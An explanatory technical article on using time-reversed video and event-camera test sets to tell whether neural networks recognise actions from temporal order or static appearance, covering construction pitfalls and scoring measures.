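# Time-reversed test sets: testing whether a neural network uses temporal order or static appearance

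## The question a reversed test set is meant to answer

A time-reversed test set is an ordinary set of test examples played backwards. The examples are videos or output from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of pictures. Researchers use the set to find out whether a neural network recognises actions from the order of events or just from what the scene looks like. They train the network on forward examples only, test it on both the forward and backward versions, and measure how far its accuracy falls when the examples are reversed.

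A clip of someone opening a door starts with the door shut and ends with it wide open. Played backwards, the same frames show someone closing it. A classifier (a network that assigns each clip one label from a fixed list) cannot tell the two clips apart if it ignores frame order, because both contain the same frames. Price and Damen (2019), in *Retro-Actions*, make the same observation about opening and closing a jar. Such pairs are common. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists about two dozen for human actions alone, including zipping and unzipping. Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, call these pairs chiral because each action is roughly the mirror image of the other in time.

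Swimming, by contrast, can be identified from one frame with a pool in it, so a network trained on such clips doesn't need to learn what a stroke looks like. The pool is a spatial shortcut, a static cue that predicts the label without the action being recognised. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, explain why networks rely on shortcuts. If a cue that merely accompanies the label is enough for high accuracy on the training data, training puts little pressure on the network to learn anything harder, even when it has the capacity. Such a cue can be changed without changing the correct label, as when a frog is moved from a swamp to a desert.

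Networks do rely on static appearance. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used clips in which a person performs one action against the background of another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. Given five labels to choose from, a standard video classifier named the person's action in 36% of clips and the background's in 55%. InternVL3-78B, a large video-language model (one that takes video and text and answers questions), named the person's action in 46% and the background's in 48%.

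In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) used human viewers to test how many actions need temporal order to be recognized. They showed clips with the frames in random order, alternating between the left and right halves of the screen to remove any impression of movement. From 574 classes in two large datasets, they selected the 50 where recognition dropped most.

Networks can use shortcuts even on those 50 classes. In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) took the 32 classes that come from the Kinetics dataset and painted the people out of the clips. The video network TimeSformer kept 77% of its normal accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair to the human viewers, because they had to choose among a handful of similar labels, while the network had to separate all 32 classes,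 a task in which backgrounds help more. Still, a network may be able to recognise a class without temporal order even when people cannot. A high score on an ordinary test set therefore doesn't show how the network reached it, and finding out requires changing the input.

### Frames, events and spikes

A video is a sequence of frames, *I*₁, *I*₂, …, *I*ₙ, and its reversal is *I*ₙ, …, *I*₂, *I*₁. Temporal order is the order of the frames, and static appearance is whatever remains when that order is discarded.

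Instead of taking frames, each pixel of an event camera works independently. It stores the brightness level at which it last sent an event, and sends a new one once the brightness has moved away from that level by a set amount. A still scene in front of a still camera therefore produces almost no events. Each event consists of the pixel's position (*x*, *y*), the time *t*, and a polarity *p*, which is ON if the brightness rose and OFF if it fell. A recording, or event stream, is a list of these quadruples (*x*, *y*, *t*, *p*).

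A network trained on events does not have to use time, even though only change triggers an event. Adding up the events from a short window produces an outline of whatever moved. Vicente-Sola, Manna and colleagues (2022), in *Spiking Neural Networks for event-based action recognition*, prepare their data this way, as most others in the field do. They cut the stream into windows and turn each into an image with one channel per polarity. A network can recognise an arm in such an image without any information about what came before it.

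Researchers often use spiking neural networks with event data. An ordinary artificial neuron computes its output only from its present input, whereas a spiking neuron has an internal level that carries over between inputs. Each incoming pulse raises or lowers this level, and some of it drains away between pulses. When the level reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse and the level drops, either to zero or by the amount of the threshold. Its output therefore depends on which pulses arrived earlier and how long ago. This makes sensitivity to order possible, but training may not produce it, which is one reason to run the reversed test on these networks.

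### Four things called temporal information

People may mean different things when they say that a network "uses temporal information", and playing a clip backwards disrupts only some of them.

One is direction, as with the door: the same change, run one way or the other. Reversal tests this head on.

Another is the order of stages. To make an omelette, a cook cracks the eggs, whisks them and pours them into the pan. Reversal puts these stages in the opposite order, so it tests this too, but only to a limited extent, because three stages have five possible wrong orders and reversal tries just one. A sequence that ends as it began, such as raising an arm and lowering it again, keeps its stages in the same order when reversed.

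Local motion is what happens between neighbouring frames: this patch moved left by four pixels. Here a little calculus helps. If an object has position *x*(*t*) in a clip of length *T*, its position in the reversed clip is *x*(*T* − *t*), and its velocity is −*x*′(*T* − *t*). The sign flips and the size does not. So reversal tests whether a network uses the direction of motion, but a network that registers only how much is moving, and where, receives the same evidence as before. (Acceleration, the second derivative, keeps its sign. A ball tossed up and caught therefore still obeys gravity when the clip runs backwards.)

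The last kind of temporal information is speed and rhythm. Reversing a clip of someone clapping twice a second doesn't change the rate. A network that tells slow clapping from fast relies entirely on timing, yet it may be just as accurate on reversed clips.

### The protocol and the simple reading of it

Researchers train the network on forward examples. Without further training, they measure its accuracy on the normal test set, then on the same test set with each clip reversed in time but its label unchanged. The reversal drop is the difference between the two accuracies, in percentage points.

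Suppose the only classes are opening and closing a door, and the test set contains every clip together with its mirror image in time. A network that follows the order perfectly scores 100% on the forward clips. When the clips are reversed, it classifies every opening as a closing and vice versa, so it scores 0%. An order-blind model, whose output is the same for every ordering of the frames, must give both clips in each pair the same answer. Exactly one of the two is right, so it scores 50% in either direction and its reversal drop is zero. If the classes are instead swimming and skiing, a network that distinguishes them by water and snow scores 100% in both directions. Its reversal drop is also zero, but its forward score gives no sign that it ignores order.

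The simple reading of cases like these is that a large drop means the network relies on temporal order, and no drop means static appearance was enough. When Xie, Sun and colleagues (2017) ran the protocol in *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, their video network kept all its accuracy on one dataset and lost two thirds of it on another, which fits that reading well. But accuracy can also drop just because backward clips are unlike the training data. And a network can rely on order without following the whole movement, since a door that is shut in the first frame is probably about to open. Bagad and Zisserman found that a single frame from the very start or end of a clip helps somewhat in telling opposite actions apart, though all the frames together do much better.

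Five datasets recur in this work:

- Kinetics holds clips from YouTube, about ten seconds each, of 400 human activities such as windsurfing and playing the violin. The original release has about 240,000 training clips.
- Something-Something consists of clips of two to six seconds in which people perform 174 simple actions with everyday objects. The labels leave the object open, as in "Pushing something from left to right", so that the object does not betray the action.
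- DVS Gesture, from IBM, contains event-camera recordings of 11 hand and arm gestures.
- N-MNIST consists of handwritten digits that an event camera recorded from a screen. The digits have no action in them, and the movement in the recordings comes from the sensor.
- Spiking Heidelberg Digits (SHD) holds spoken digits in German and English, which a model of the inner ear turned into pulses on 700 channels. Each event has a channel and a time, with no image position and no polarity.

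### The arrow of time

Before the reversed test came into use, computer vision researchers played videos backwards for a different purpose. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time*, Pickup, Pan and colleagues (2014) tested whether a program could tell if a video was running forwards or backwards. They collected 180 short YouTube clips, leaving out those whose content gave away the direction, such as clips of cars, which mostly drive forwards, so that only the physics of the scene remained as a clue. Their best method counted how often each of 4,000 small motion patterns appeared in a clip, and trained a classifier on the counts for the clips and their reversals. It was right on 90%, 77% and 75% of the clips in three test splits. Although 155 of the 180 clips ran forwards, the method could not improve its accuracy by always guessing "forwards", because it subtracted the reversed clip's score from the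 original's, so reversing the input reversed the prediction. Pickup and colleagues concluded that the statistics of natural video are not symmetric in time, since otherwise no method could beat chance.

In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time*, Wei, Lim and colleagues (2018) applied neural networks to the task, using far larger collections of video, and found that much of the apparent success could come from traces of video compression and camera motion. On UCF101, a set of YouTube clips of 101 human actions, their network reached 98%. Many of those clips have black borders in which compression leaves faint patterns that differ between forward and backward play, and blanking the borders lowered accuracy to 90%. The network could also use camera operators' habits, such as zooming in. On the clips that could be stabilised, removing camera motion lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%. After both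 corrections, the network scored 81% on 147,000 clips from Flickr, level with human viewers, and 79% on clips from Kinetics, where people scored 83%.

In *Video Time*, Ghodrati, Gavves and Snoek (2018) used the task to compare video encoders, the parts of a network that turn frames into features. They treated temporal asymmetry as one of three properties of time in video, along with continuity and causality, and tested how well each encoder could pick it up. On UCF101, where guessing gives 50%, C3D, which slides filters over small blocks of space and time, scored 57.1%. An LSTM, which takes in frames one after another and carries a memory forward, scored 67.5%, and their own encoder scored 79.4%. They don't describe removing borders or camera motion, so part of these scores may come from artefacts like those Wei and colleagues found in the same dataset. The gap between C3D and the LSTM is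 harder to explain that way, since both were given the same clips.

Detecting the direction of a clip and classifying reversed clips differ in what the network learns. An arrow-of-time model trains on both forward and backward clips, with direction as the label. If it succeeds, the footage contains a sign of direction and the architecture can learn to find it. In a reversed test, the network has trained only on forward clips, with actions as the labels, so the result concerns what that particular network uses after that training.

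Pickup and colleagues give automatic doors opening and closing as a case where the reversed video looks normal, so an arrow-of-time model can only guess the direction. A classifier of door actions, however, should change its answer every time the video is reversed. A reversed video of a diver hitting the water is obviously reversed, because the splash gathers back into the pool, but a classifier may still answer "diving" without being wrong.

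Ghodrati and colleagues also found that C3D was worse than the LSTM at telling forwards from backwards but better at naming the actions in Something-Something, which depend heavily on order. C3D scored 28.2% on naming the action, against 15.7% for the LSTM. The size of that gap means little, because C3D received 16 frames and the LSTM four.

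## How to build a reversed test set from video or event data

Most video networks receive only a few frames from each clip, often 8 or 16, which a sampling step selects. Reversing the clip before sampling gives a slightly different test set than reversing the sampled frames.

PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._temporal* contains a typical sampling rule. It spaces the sample points evenly from the first frame to the last and rounds each one down to a whole number. For five samples from a ten-frame clip numbered 0 to 9, the points are 0, 2.25, 4.5, 6.75 and 9, which round down to frames 0, 2, 4, 6 and 9. Reversing after sampling gives 9, 6, 4, 2, 0. Reversing before sampling gives 9, 7, 5, 3, 0, and three of those frames (7, 5 and 3) are not in the forward sample.

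Sampling frames before reversing them is usually safer, because reversing the video first can change which frames are sampled. If both test sets contain exactly the same frames, an order-blind model must score the same on both, and any drop in accuracy must come from the order. If the frames differ, part of the drop may come from the new frames, though this effect is probably small because neighbouring frames look much alike. Rahman (2026) sampled first in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, rearranging only the frames that each model's own preprocessing had already picked.

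Short clips are an exception. When a clip has fewer frames than the network needs, MMAction2, a software toolkit for video recognition, can either start again from the beginning or repeat the last frame. Suppose the network needs eight frames, the clip has six, and the toolkit repeats the last one. The forward input is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. Reversing after sampling gives 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which opens with a frozen picture, and that never happened in training. Reversing first gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, with the freeze at the end, as in training. It may be simplest to leave such clips out.

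Random sampling also needs care. One of MMAction2's samplers cuts the clip into equal segments and picks a random frame from each, with a fixed seed at test time so that results are repeatable. The seed fixes the positions within the segments, so the same seed generally selects different frames from a reversed file.

### What should stay the same

The frame rate should stay the same, because a change of speed may affect the network's predictions. The crop should also stay the same. Many test procedures average predictions over several crops of the same clip, and MMAction2's ten-crop option includes mirror images, which can undo the reversal of horizontal motion. For example, an object pushed from left to right moves from right to left when the clip runs backwards, but moves from left to right again when the reversed clip is mirrored.

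Price and Damen used a single centre crop to keep mirror images from changing the labels. They also found that randomly flipping training clips without changing their labels lowered accuracy from 74% to 41% on the six Something-Something classes that depend on horizontal direction.

If a model receives audio, the sound can reveal whether a clip has been reversed. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) reversed 800 videos of processes with a clear direction, such as pouring and melting. It kept the original frame rate and removed the audio from both the forward and reversed versions.

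Video-language models attach a position code to each frame to mark its place in the sequence, and some add a written timestamp. In an ordinary reversed test, the codes and timestamps should run forwards in the new order, as they would for any other video. If the frames keep their old codes, the codes run in the opposite direction to the pictures, which is a different experiment. Rahman ran both versions and found that changing the codes alone reversed the direction of the events that one model, Molmo2, reported.

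### Reversing an event stream

An event stream has no frames to rearrange, so the timestamps have to change. Yu, Sun and Goodman (2025), in *Beyond Rate Coding*, did this with the spoken digits of SHD. In each recording they found the first and last events on any channel, at times *t*_start and *t*_end, and moved every event at time *t* to

*t*′ = *t*_start + *t*_end − *t*.

The first event moves to the end of this active window and the last to its beginning. Reversal doesn't change the number of events in each channel or the lengths of the intervals between events. Events that coincided on two channels still coincide, because all the channels share one window. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on the reversed digits.

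The window matters because many recordings have silence at either end, often including padding that brings them to a common length. Suppose a digit's events run from 50 to 650 milliseconds in a 1,000-millisecond array. With the formula above, the reversed digit still runs from 50 to 650. Reversing the whole array, with *t*′ = 1,000 − *t*, moves it to 350 to 950. The first event then arrives 300 milliseconds later, and if the network's answer is read at the last time step, only 50 milliseconds remain after the word instead of 350. These changes alone could lower accuracy, even on a word that sounded the same in both directions.

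Tonic, a software library for event data, has a function called *RandomTimeReversal* that uses *t*′ = max(*t*) − *t*. This ignores padding at the end but removes the silence at the start, so the digit runs from 0 to 600 milliseconds and arrives 50 milliseconds early. Shifting every training and test recording so that its first event is at time zero fixes this, and Tonic has another function that does so. By default, *RandomTimeReversal* reverses each recording with a probability of 0.5, which adds useful variety to training data but would leave about half of a test set running forwards.

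Many networks receive events that software has already sorted into time bins, and here too the order of operations matters. *A Lightweight Spatiotemporal Network for Online Eye Tracking with Event Camera* (Pei, Brüers et al., 2024) reverses the data after binning. In its method, an event contributes only to bins at or after its own time, which leaves a short trace after the event. Reversing the bins puts the trace before the event. This is unlikely to hurt the paper's network, which trains on data reversed in the same way, but a network trained only on forward data would not have had such traces in its training data.

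### Why polarity has to be swapped

SHD has no polarity, so changing the timestamps is enough, but event-camera recordings also need their polarities swapped. Let *L*(*t*) be the brightness at one pixel, on the logarithmic scale that these cameras use, in a recording of length *T*. In the reversed scene the brightness is *L*(*T* − *t*), which falls wherever the original rose, so every ON event has to become an OFF event and vice versa. Pei and colleagues swap the polarities for this reason, and Tonic's function does so by default.

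A white ball moving right across a dark background produces ON events along its front edge and OFF events along its back edge. Reversing only the timestamps makes the ball move left with OFF events in front and ON events behind, which is the pattern of a dark ball on a light background. A drop in accuracy could then come from either the reversed contrast or the reversed time order.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Regularization of Event-based Learning by Reversing and Drifting*, treat time reversal and polarity reversal as separate operations because they want to make training data more varied by imitating different changes in brightness. A test set meant to show the same scene backwards needs both reversals together.

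Even then, the result only approximates what a camera would record if it filmed the reversed scene. Let a pixel's brightness be *L*(*t*) = *t* for one second, and let the pixel send an event whenever the brightness has moved 0.3 from its stored level, which starts at 0. It sends ON events at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds. Reversing the timestamps over the full second and swapping the polarity gives OFF events at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 seconds. A camera filming the reversed scene would start with a stored level of 1 and record OFF events at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 seconds as the brightness fell, each 0.2 seconds later than in the reversed data.

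The mismatch arises because an event marks the end of a change, and reversing the recording puts the event at the start of that change.

Reversing within the active window, from 0.3 to 0.9, gives the right times here only because there is a single pixel that brightens steadily. With more pixels, one window cannot correct them all. For example, a second pixel with *L*(*t*) = 0.8*t* produces ON events at 0.375 and 0.75. Reversing within the shared window moves them to 0.45 and 0.825, but a camera filming the reversed scene would record events at 0.375 and 0.75.

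Real sensors depart further from the ideal. For *TimeReplayer*, a method for adding frames to a video, He, You and colleagues (2022) compared artificially reversed events with real events from the same kind of motion. The two looked similar but differed considerably, especially away from edges. He and colleagues attributed the difference to the camera's circuit and used separate networks to estimate motion from forward and reversed events.

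*v2e* (Hu, Liu and Delbruck, 2020), which presents an event camera simulator, describes several circuit features that make time-reversed recordings unrealistic. The thresholds vary between pixels, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 around a typical value of 0.3. *Improving Fast Auto-Focus with Event Polarity* (2023) points out that they can also differ between ON and OFF events at the same pixel. If the first pixel in the example had an OFF threshold of 0.22, a camera filming the reversed scene would record four OFF events, but the reversed recording would still contain three.

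Each pixel also sends a spontaneous ON event about every ten seconds because charge leaks inside the circuit. On a 128 by 128 pixel sensor, that makes roughly 1,600 a second. Swapping the polarity turns them into OFF events, which this leak does not produce.

Finally, a pixel takes time to settle after an edge has passed and keeps sending events until it does. Hu and colleagues give typical times of about 1 millisecond in bright indoor light and tens of milliseconds in very dim light. In a reversed recording, these late events come before the edge. In good light, this would hardly affect a network that adds up events over tens of milliseconds.

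*v2e* turns ordinary video into events, so reversing the video before simulating the camera avoids the problem. This isn't possible for recordings from a real event camera, such as those in DVS Gesture, so a small drop in accuracy when they are reversed may come from the sensor.

### Whether the label still fits

The usual protocol leaves every label unchanged, even though the label may no longer describe the reversed clip. Price and Damen sorted the classes in Something-Something and Jester, a dataset of 148,000 clips of 27 hand gestures, by how reversal affects them.

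A class is invariant if its clips keep their label when reversed, as clips of clapping would. Two classes are equivariant if reversing any clip from either class produces an example of the other, as with covering and uncovering something. The remaining classes are called novel-generating because their reversed clips belong to no class in the dataset.

A novel-generating class can still look natural in reverse. "Putting something underneath something" becomes taking it out from underneath, an ordinary action that Something-Something has no label for. Other reversed clips are unnatural. Some break the laws of physics, as when a dropped object rises from the floor or a burning candle grows. Others are only improbable, such as someone taking a plate from the cupboard, drying it and putting it on the drying rack.

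| Dataset | Invariant | Equivariant | Novel, natural in reverse | Novel, unnatural in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jester | 8 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Something-Something | 34 | 32 | 28 | 80 |

When a video is reversed, a network that follows the action should keep its answer on an invariant class. On an equivariant class it should switch to the opposite action, as with the opening and closing doors, and so be marked wrong under the original label. No label fits a growing candle, so it is unclear what the network should answer. Nearly half the classes in Something-Something are unnatural in this way when reversed, and a single accuracy figure for the dataset mixes them with the rest.

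Price and Damen checked their invariant and equivariant classes with 257 online workers. The workers saw a forward clip of a class next to a reversed clip that should belong to the same class, and chose the better example without being told that one ran backwards. A class passed if the forward clip's share of the choices was within three standard deviations of 50%. All 22 Jester classes and 64 of the 66 Something-Something classes passed. The workers' preference for the forward clip was strongest for "pretending to throw something", in which the hand speeds up and slows down unevenly. The test is lenient, because even with 120 separate judgements per class, a class would pass if workers chose the forward clip anywhere from about 36% to 64% of the time.

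Sorting classes by hand is slow, so they also tried to automate it. They ran clips backwards through a network trained on forward clips and recorded its predictions. If the network usually classified reversed clips of class A as B, and reversed clips of B as A, the method paired the two classes. This worked on Jester, with one mistake in 27 classes. On Something-Something, where the network was only 49% accurate, the method assigned a label to 69 of the 108 classes that should have had none. Some of these pairings were reasonable, since the dataset has overlapping classes. Looking up antonyms in the dictionary database WordNet worked no better. It had no antonyms for "put" or "take", and listed "stay" as the antonym of "move".

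Questions about videos can be easier to relabel than classes. Rahman used question types whose answers change by a fixed rule when the video is reversed. "From A to B" becomes "from B to A", the direction of movement flips, and the first and last actions swap. Rahman left out questions whose new answer was not among the options.

### Reversed clips as examples of the opposite action

If a reversed clip of something opening looks like a clip of it closing, a network should be able to learn closing from clips of opening alone. Price and Damen tested this by removing one class from each of several equivariant pairs. They trained a network on the remaining classes, using reversed clips of the kept class in each pair as examples of the removed one. Then they tested the network on real clips of the removed classes.

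On the seven classes removed from Jester, the network scored 79%, compared with 93% for one trained on real examples. On the 16 removed from Something-Something, it scored 31%, compared with 62%. Also mirroring some of the clips raised the scores to 82% and 40%. Guessing would give about 3% and 1%, so the network learned a good deal about the opposite action from the reversed clips.

The reversed clips were still much less useful than real clips. One reason may be that the network was trained on one class of each pair only forwards and the other only in reverse. It could tell the two classes apart by any trace that reversal leaves in a clip, but the real clips in the test have no such trace. Price and Damen suspect that this happened with motion blur. Their network confused clips of a camera turning up or right with clips of it turning down or left, and its training clips never included the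 blur of a camera turning up or right.

### An error in the input pipeline

After submitting the final version of their paper, Price and Damen found that their code had been scrambling the frames. It put colour before time in each clip's data, but the network needed time before colour. The part of the network that should have processed one frame at a time, in red, green and blue, mostly received a single colour from three successive frames. The program did not crash, because both arrangements contain the same number of values.

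As a result, accuracy on Something-Something rose from 45.0% with the correct arrangement to 49.5% with the wrong one. It rose from 53.1% to 62.2% on equivariant classes, but only from 36.1% to 36.3% on invariant classes. Price and Damen think the scrambled input let the single-frame part of the network detect changes over time, and the difference in gains between the two kinds of class supports this explanation. They kept the results because the error did not alter their conclusions. In a reversed test, however, the same error would make a part of the network that is meant to be insensitive to order respond to it.

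It is also easy to reverse the wrong dimension of the data. Code that reverses the first dimension of an array works only if that dimension is time. If it is colour, the code swaps red with blue and leaves the frames in their original order. Tonic's function reverses the first two dimensions of binned data, which should be time and polarity. If someone has already merged the polarities, the second dimension may be the rows of the image, and reversing it turns the picture upside down.

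Running an order-blind control model, such as one that averages its predictions for single frames, through the same pipeline can expose all of these errors. If the reversal comes after sampling or binning, the model's prediction for each clip should stay the same apart from rounding, so its reversal drop should be zero. With event-camera data, the model must also ignore polarity, because swapping ON and OFF changes what each frame contains.

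## How to score the change

The absolute reversal drop is *F* − *R*, where *F* is the network's score on forward clips and *R* is its score on reversed ones. Dividing this by *F* gives the relative drop, (*F* − *R*)/*F*, which helps compare networks of different strength. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 30% to 10% are both 20 points, but the first network loses a quarter of its accuracy and the second loses two thirds.

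Neither figure accounts for guessing. On two-option questions, a model that falls from 60% to 50%, the score from guessing, has a relative drop of only 17%. Dividing the drop by *F* − *C*, where *C* is the score from guessing, shows how much of its advantage over guessing the model has lost.

*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) tested video-language models on forward, reversed and shuffled videos. The table shows the drops for one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The Vinoground questions ask which of two captions fits a video, and the captions differ only in the order of events.

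| Benchmark | Chance | Forward | Shuffled | Reversed | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Drop ÷ (forward − chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 44.3% | 73.9% | 65.2% | 57.2% | 16.7 | 23% | 57% |
| TVBench | 33.3% | 54.7% | 42.3% | 33.7% | 21.0 | 38% | 98% |
| Vinoground (captions) | 50.0% | 61.1% | 49.5% | 38.7% | 22.4 | 37% | 202% |

TVBench and Vinoground have similar values for the first two measures of the drop but differ in the last column. On TVBench the model lost nearly all its advantage over guessing, while on Vinoground it ended up as far below chance as it had been above it. The last column is unreliable when the forward score *F* is close to chance, because a small error in *F* then changes the result a lot.

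### Chance, the order-blind level and the forward score

A reversed score equal to the forward score means that reversal had no net effect. It is often wrong to treat chance as the opposite extreme, where the network has no useful information left.

Suppose a test set has ten classes in five opposite pairs, such as opening and closing a door, and any frame shows which pair a clip belongs to but not the direction. Chance is 10%. A model that ignores order can identify the pair and guess the direction, so it scores 50%. Now suppose another network scores 90% on forward clips and 10% on reversed ones. Its reversed score equals chance, but the frames still show the pair. If reversal had only removed the information about order, the network could have used the frames' static appearance to score about 50%. Since it scores far lower, something in the reversed input must be leading it to wrong answers.

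This is why the order-blind level is usually the most useful comparison. Xie and colleagues tested a video network on reversed Something-Something clips. It scored 15%, far above chance (0.6% for 174 classes) but less than half the score of a nearly order-blind version of the network.

Yu and colleagues compared spiking networks with a conventional network that received only the number of spikes in each channel. On reversed recordings of the original SHD spoken digits, the spiking networks did worse than this count-only network. When Yu and colleagues moved a growing share of the reversed spikes to random times, the spiking networks' accuracy rose. Randomising the times destroys information, so it is hard to see how it could help unless the reversed timing had been misleading the networks.

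They also made a version of SHD in which each channel has the same number of spikes in every recording, so the count-only network performs at chance. The spiking networks still scored above chance on reversed recordings from this version, so they must have used some feature of the timing that reversal preserves, such as the intervals between spikes.

The order-blind level is only an approximate threshold. A network that could use order during training may have learned less about static cues than one trained without order, so a reversed score slightly below the order-blind level is weak evidence that the network uses order. Testing the same network on shuffled frames gives a second comparison. On TVBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost exactly at chance on reversed videos but 9 points above chance on shuffled ones, so the shuffled frames still held evidence it could use.

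### Accuracy against swapped labels

A low reversed score doesn't show which classes the network predicted instead. In the ten-class example, the wrong predictions might all be the opposite action, as expected if the network uses temporal order, or they might be spread across the other pairs because the network can't reliably recognize actions in backward clips.

Scoring the reversed clips against swapped labels distinguishes these cases. If reversal turns two classes into each other, as with opening and closing, the correct answer for a reversed clip of opening is "closing". The network in the example would score 90% on this measure in the first case and close to zero in the second.

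With only two options, every answer that is wrong under the original label is right under the swapped one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 38.7% on reversed Vinoground videos under the original labels, so it scores 61.3% under the swapped labels, almost the same as its 61.1% on the forward videos. The swapped score is more meaningful when the other caption fits the reversed video well.

Price and Damen counted only the clips that their network classified correctly when played forwards, and computed the share that it assigned to the opposite class when played in reverse. This leaves out clips that the network never recognised, whose reversed predictions mean little. To pair classes automatically, they multiplied two such shares, from A to B and from B to A. If a network answers "closing" to nearly everything, 95% of clips might switch from "opening" to "closing" but only 5% the other way, and the product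 would be about 0.05.

The cut-off that gave the most correct matches was 0.80 on Jester but only 0.06 on Something-Something. A product of 0.06 results if only a quarter of the reversed clips in each class move to the other class, so even in true pairs many reversed clips can end up outside the opposite class.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to video encoders. It uses a list of opposite verbs to calculate a "semantic flip rate" on reversed clips from EGTEA, a set of kitchen videos. The rate was 0.77 for the encoder V-JEPA 2, 0.61 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.43 for VideoPrism. These values depend on the verb list, so only the ranking can be compared with results on other datasets.

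The paper also measures how similar each encoder's features are for a clip and its reversal, where 1 means they point in the same direction. V-JEPA 2.1 had a higher flip rate than V-JEPA 2 (0.81), even though reversal changed its features less (a similarity of 0.48, against 0.37). Measuring how much a network's features change therefore can't replace checking which action it predicts.

### Counting changes clip by clip

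Each clip has a forward and a reversed prediction, and comparing them gives four possible outcomes: the answer stays the same, goes from right to wrong, goes from wrong to right, or goes from one wrong answer to another. If *u* of the *n* clips go from right to wrong and *v* go from wrong to right, then

reversal drop = (*u* − *v*)/*n*.

The drop in accuracy can be zero because the network's answers didn't change or because the changes cancelled out. For example, a network might detect direction perfectly but have the labels for drawers swapped. Suppose half the clips show doors and half show drawers. On forward clips, the network gets all the doors right and all the drawers wrong. On reversed clips, it gets the drawers right and the doors wrong. It scores 50% both times, just like an order-blind model, although its answer changes on every clip.

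*Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) gives a real example of such cancelling, although the experiment alters the timing of recordings rather than reversing them. Dikmen took 100 recordings of spoken commands, divided into 5-millisecond steps, and tried every possible move of a single unit of spike count to the step before or after. There were 725,070 such moves, and Dikmen recorded the classifier's answer each time.

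| Outcome | Number of moves |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 699,250 |
| Right to wrong | 5,157 |
| Wrong to right | 9,031 |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 11,632 |

Average accuracy over the recordings rose slightly, from 84.00% to 84.54%, even though 13 of the 84 recordings that the classifier originally got right had at least one move that made it wrong. Five of those 13 recordings accounted for 93% of the right-to-wrong changes. The largest group of changes was from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

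The way the test is run can also change some answers. Dikmen's classifier gave different answers to 617 of 9,981 unaltered recordings when it processed them one at a time instead of in batches of 256. Of these, 224 went from right to wrong and 198 from wrong to right, so accuracy differed by only 0.26 points. This was partly because the code let recordings in the same batch affect one another. Anyone counting changes under reversal should therefore keep the batches the same in both directions, and run the forward set twice to see how many answers change without reversal.

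### The temporal divergence score

Accuracy changes only if the model's first choice changes. For multiple-choice questions, Xue and colleagues use a finer measure, the temporal divergence score. They record the probability that a model gives to each option with the forward video, and again with the reversed video. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

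*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*qₖ*),

where *pₖ* is the probability of option *k* with the forward video and *qₖ* its probability with the reversed one. The sum runs over all the options. The score is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model gives "opening" a probability of 0.9 and "closing" 0.1 with the forward video, and 0.6 and 0.4 with the reversed one. The score is

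0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23.

The model still answers "opening", so its accuracy doesn't change, but the score reflects its loss of confidence. If the reversed probabilities were 0.1 and 0.9, the score would be 1.76. The score has no upper limit. A model that is certain of an option with the forward video but gives it only a 1% probability with the reversed video scores 4.6.

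KL divergence doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that moves from the wrong answer to the right one can score as highly as one that moves the other way. Xue and colleagues therefore first discard the questions on which average performance is better with the reversed video. Their mean score describes only the remaining questions and isn't directly comparable with an accuracy drop over the whole benchmark. KL divergence also can't be negative, so random shifts in confidence raise the mean instead of averaging out.

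They wanted to find questions that depend on the direction of time. They used three models of about 7 billion parameters each, and the mean score for each benchmark ranged from 0.04 to 0.55. After removing questions that all three models answered correctly, they chose the 200 highest-scoring questions from each benchmark. The chosen TempCompass questions averaged 4.6, ten times the mean for that benchmark, so a benchmark can contain a small group of questions that are much more sensitive than its mean suggests. A low score is harder to interpret, because the question may not depend on order, or it may depend on order that none of the three models detected.

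### The order share

Reversal can also show what a model has gained from extra training. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) trained a model to find video clips that match a text description, then compared it with its base model to see how much of the improvement depended on frame order.

They write the gain on forward clips as *a* + *b*, where *a* does not depend on order and *b* does. Reversal should leave *a* alone and change the sign of *b*, so the gain on reversed clips is *a* − *b*. Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves 2*b*, and the order share is

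*b*/(*a* + *b*) = (forward gain − reversed gain)/(2 × forward gain).

It is 0 if the model gains equally in both directions, and 1 if the forward gain becomes an equal loss on reversed clips.

SSv2-Template uses the 174 label templates of Something-Something as search queries. The score is the percentage of queries for which the top-ranked clip is correct. Training raised the score on forward clips from 22.4 to 51.9, a gain of 29.5 points, and on reversed clips from 14.4 to 26.8, a gain of 12.4 points. The order share is (29.5 − 12.4)/(2 × 29.5), or 29%.

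On CiA-Charades, where the model must tell clips of an action from clips of its opposite, the share was 77%. A second model, InternVL2-8B-RA, gained 10.5 points there on forward clips and lost 6.9 on reversed ones, so its share was 83%.

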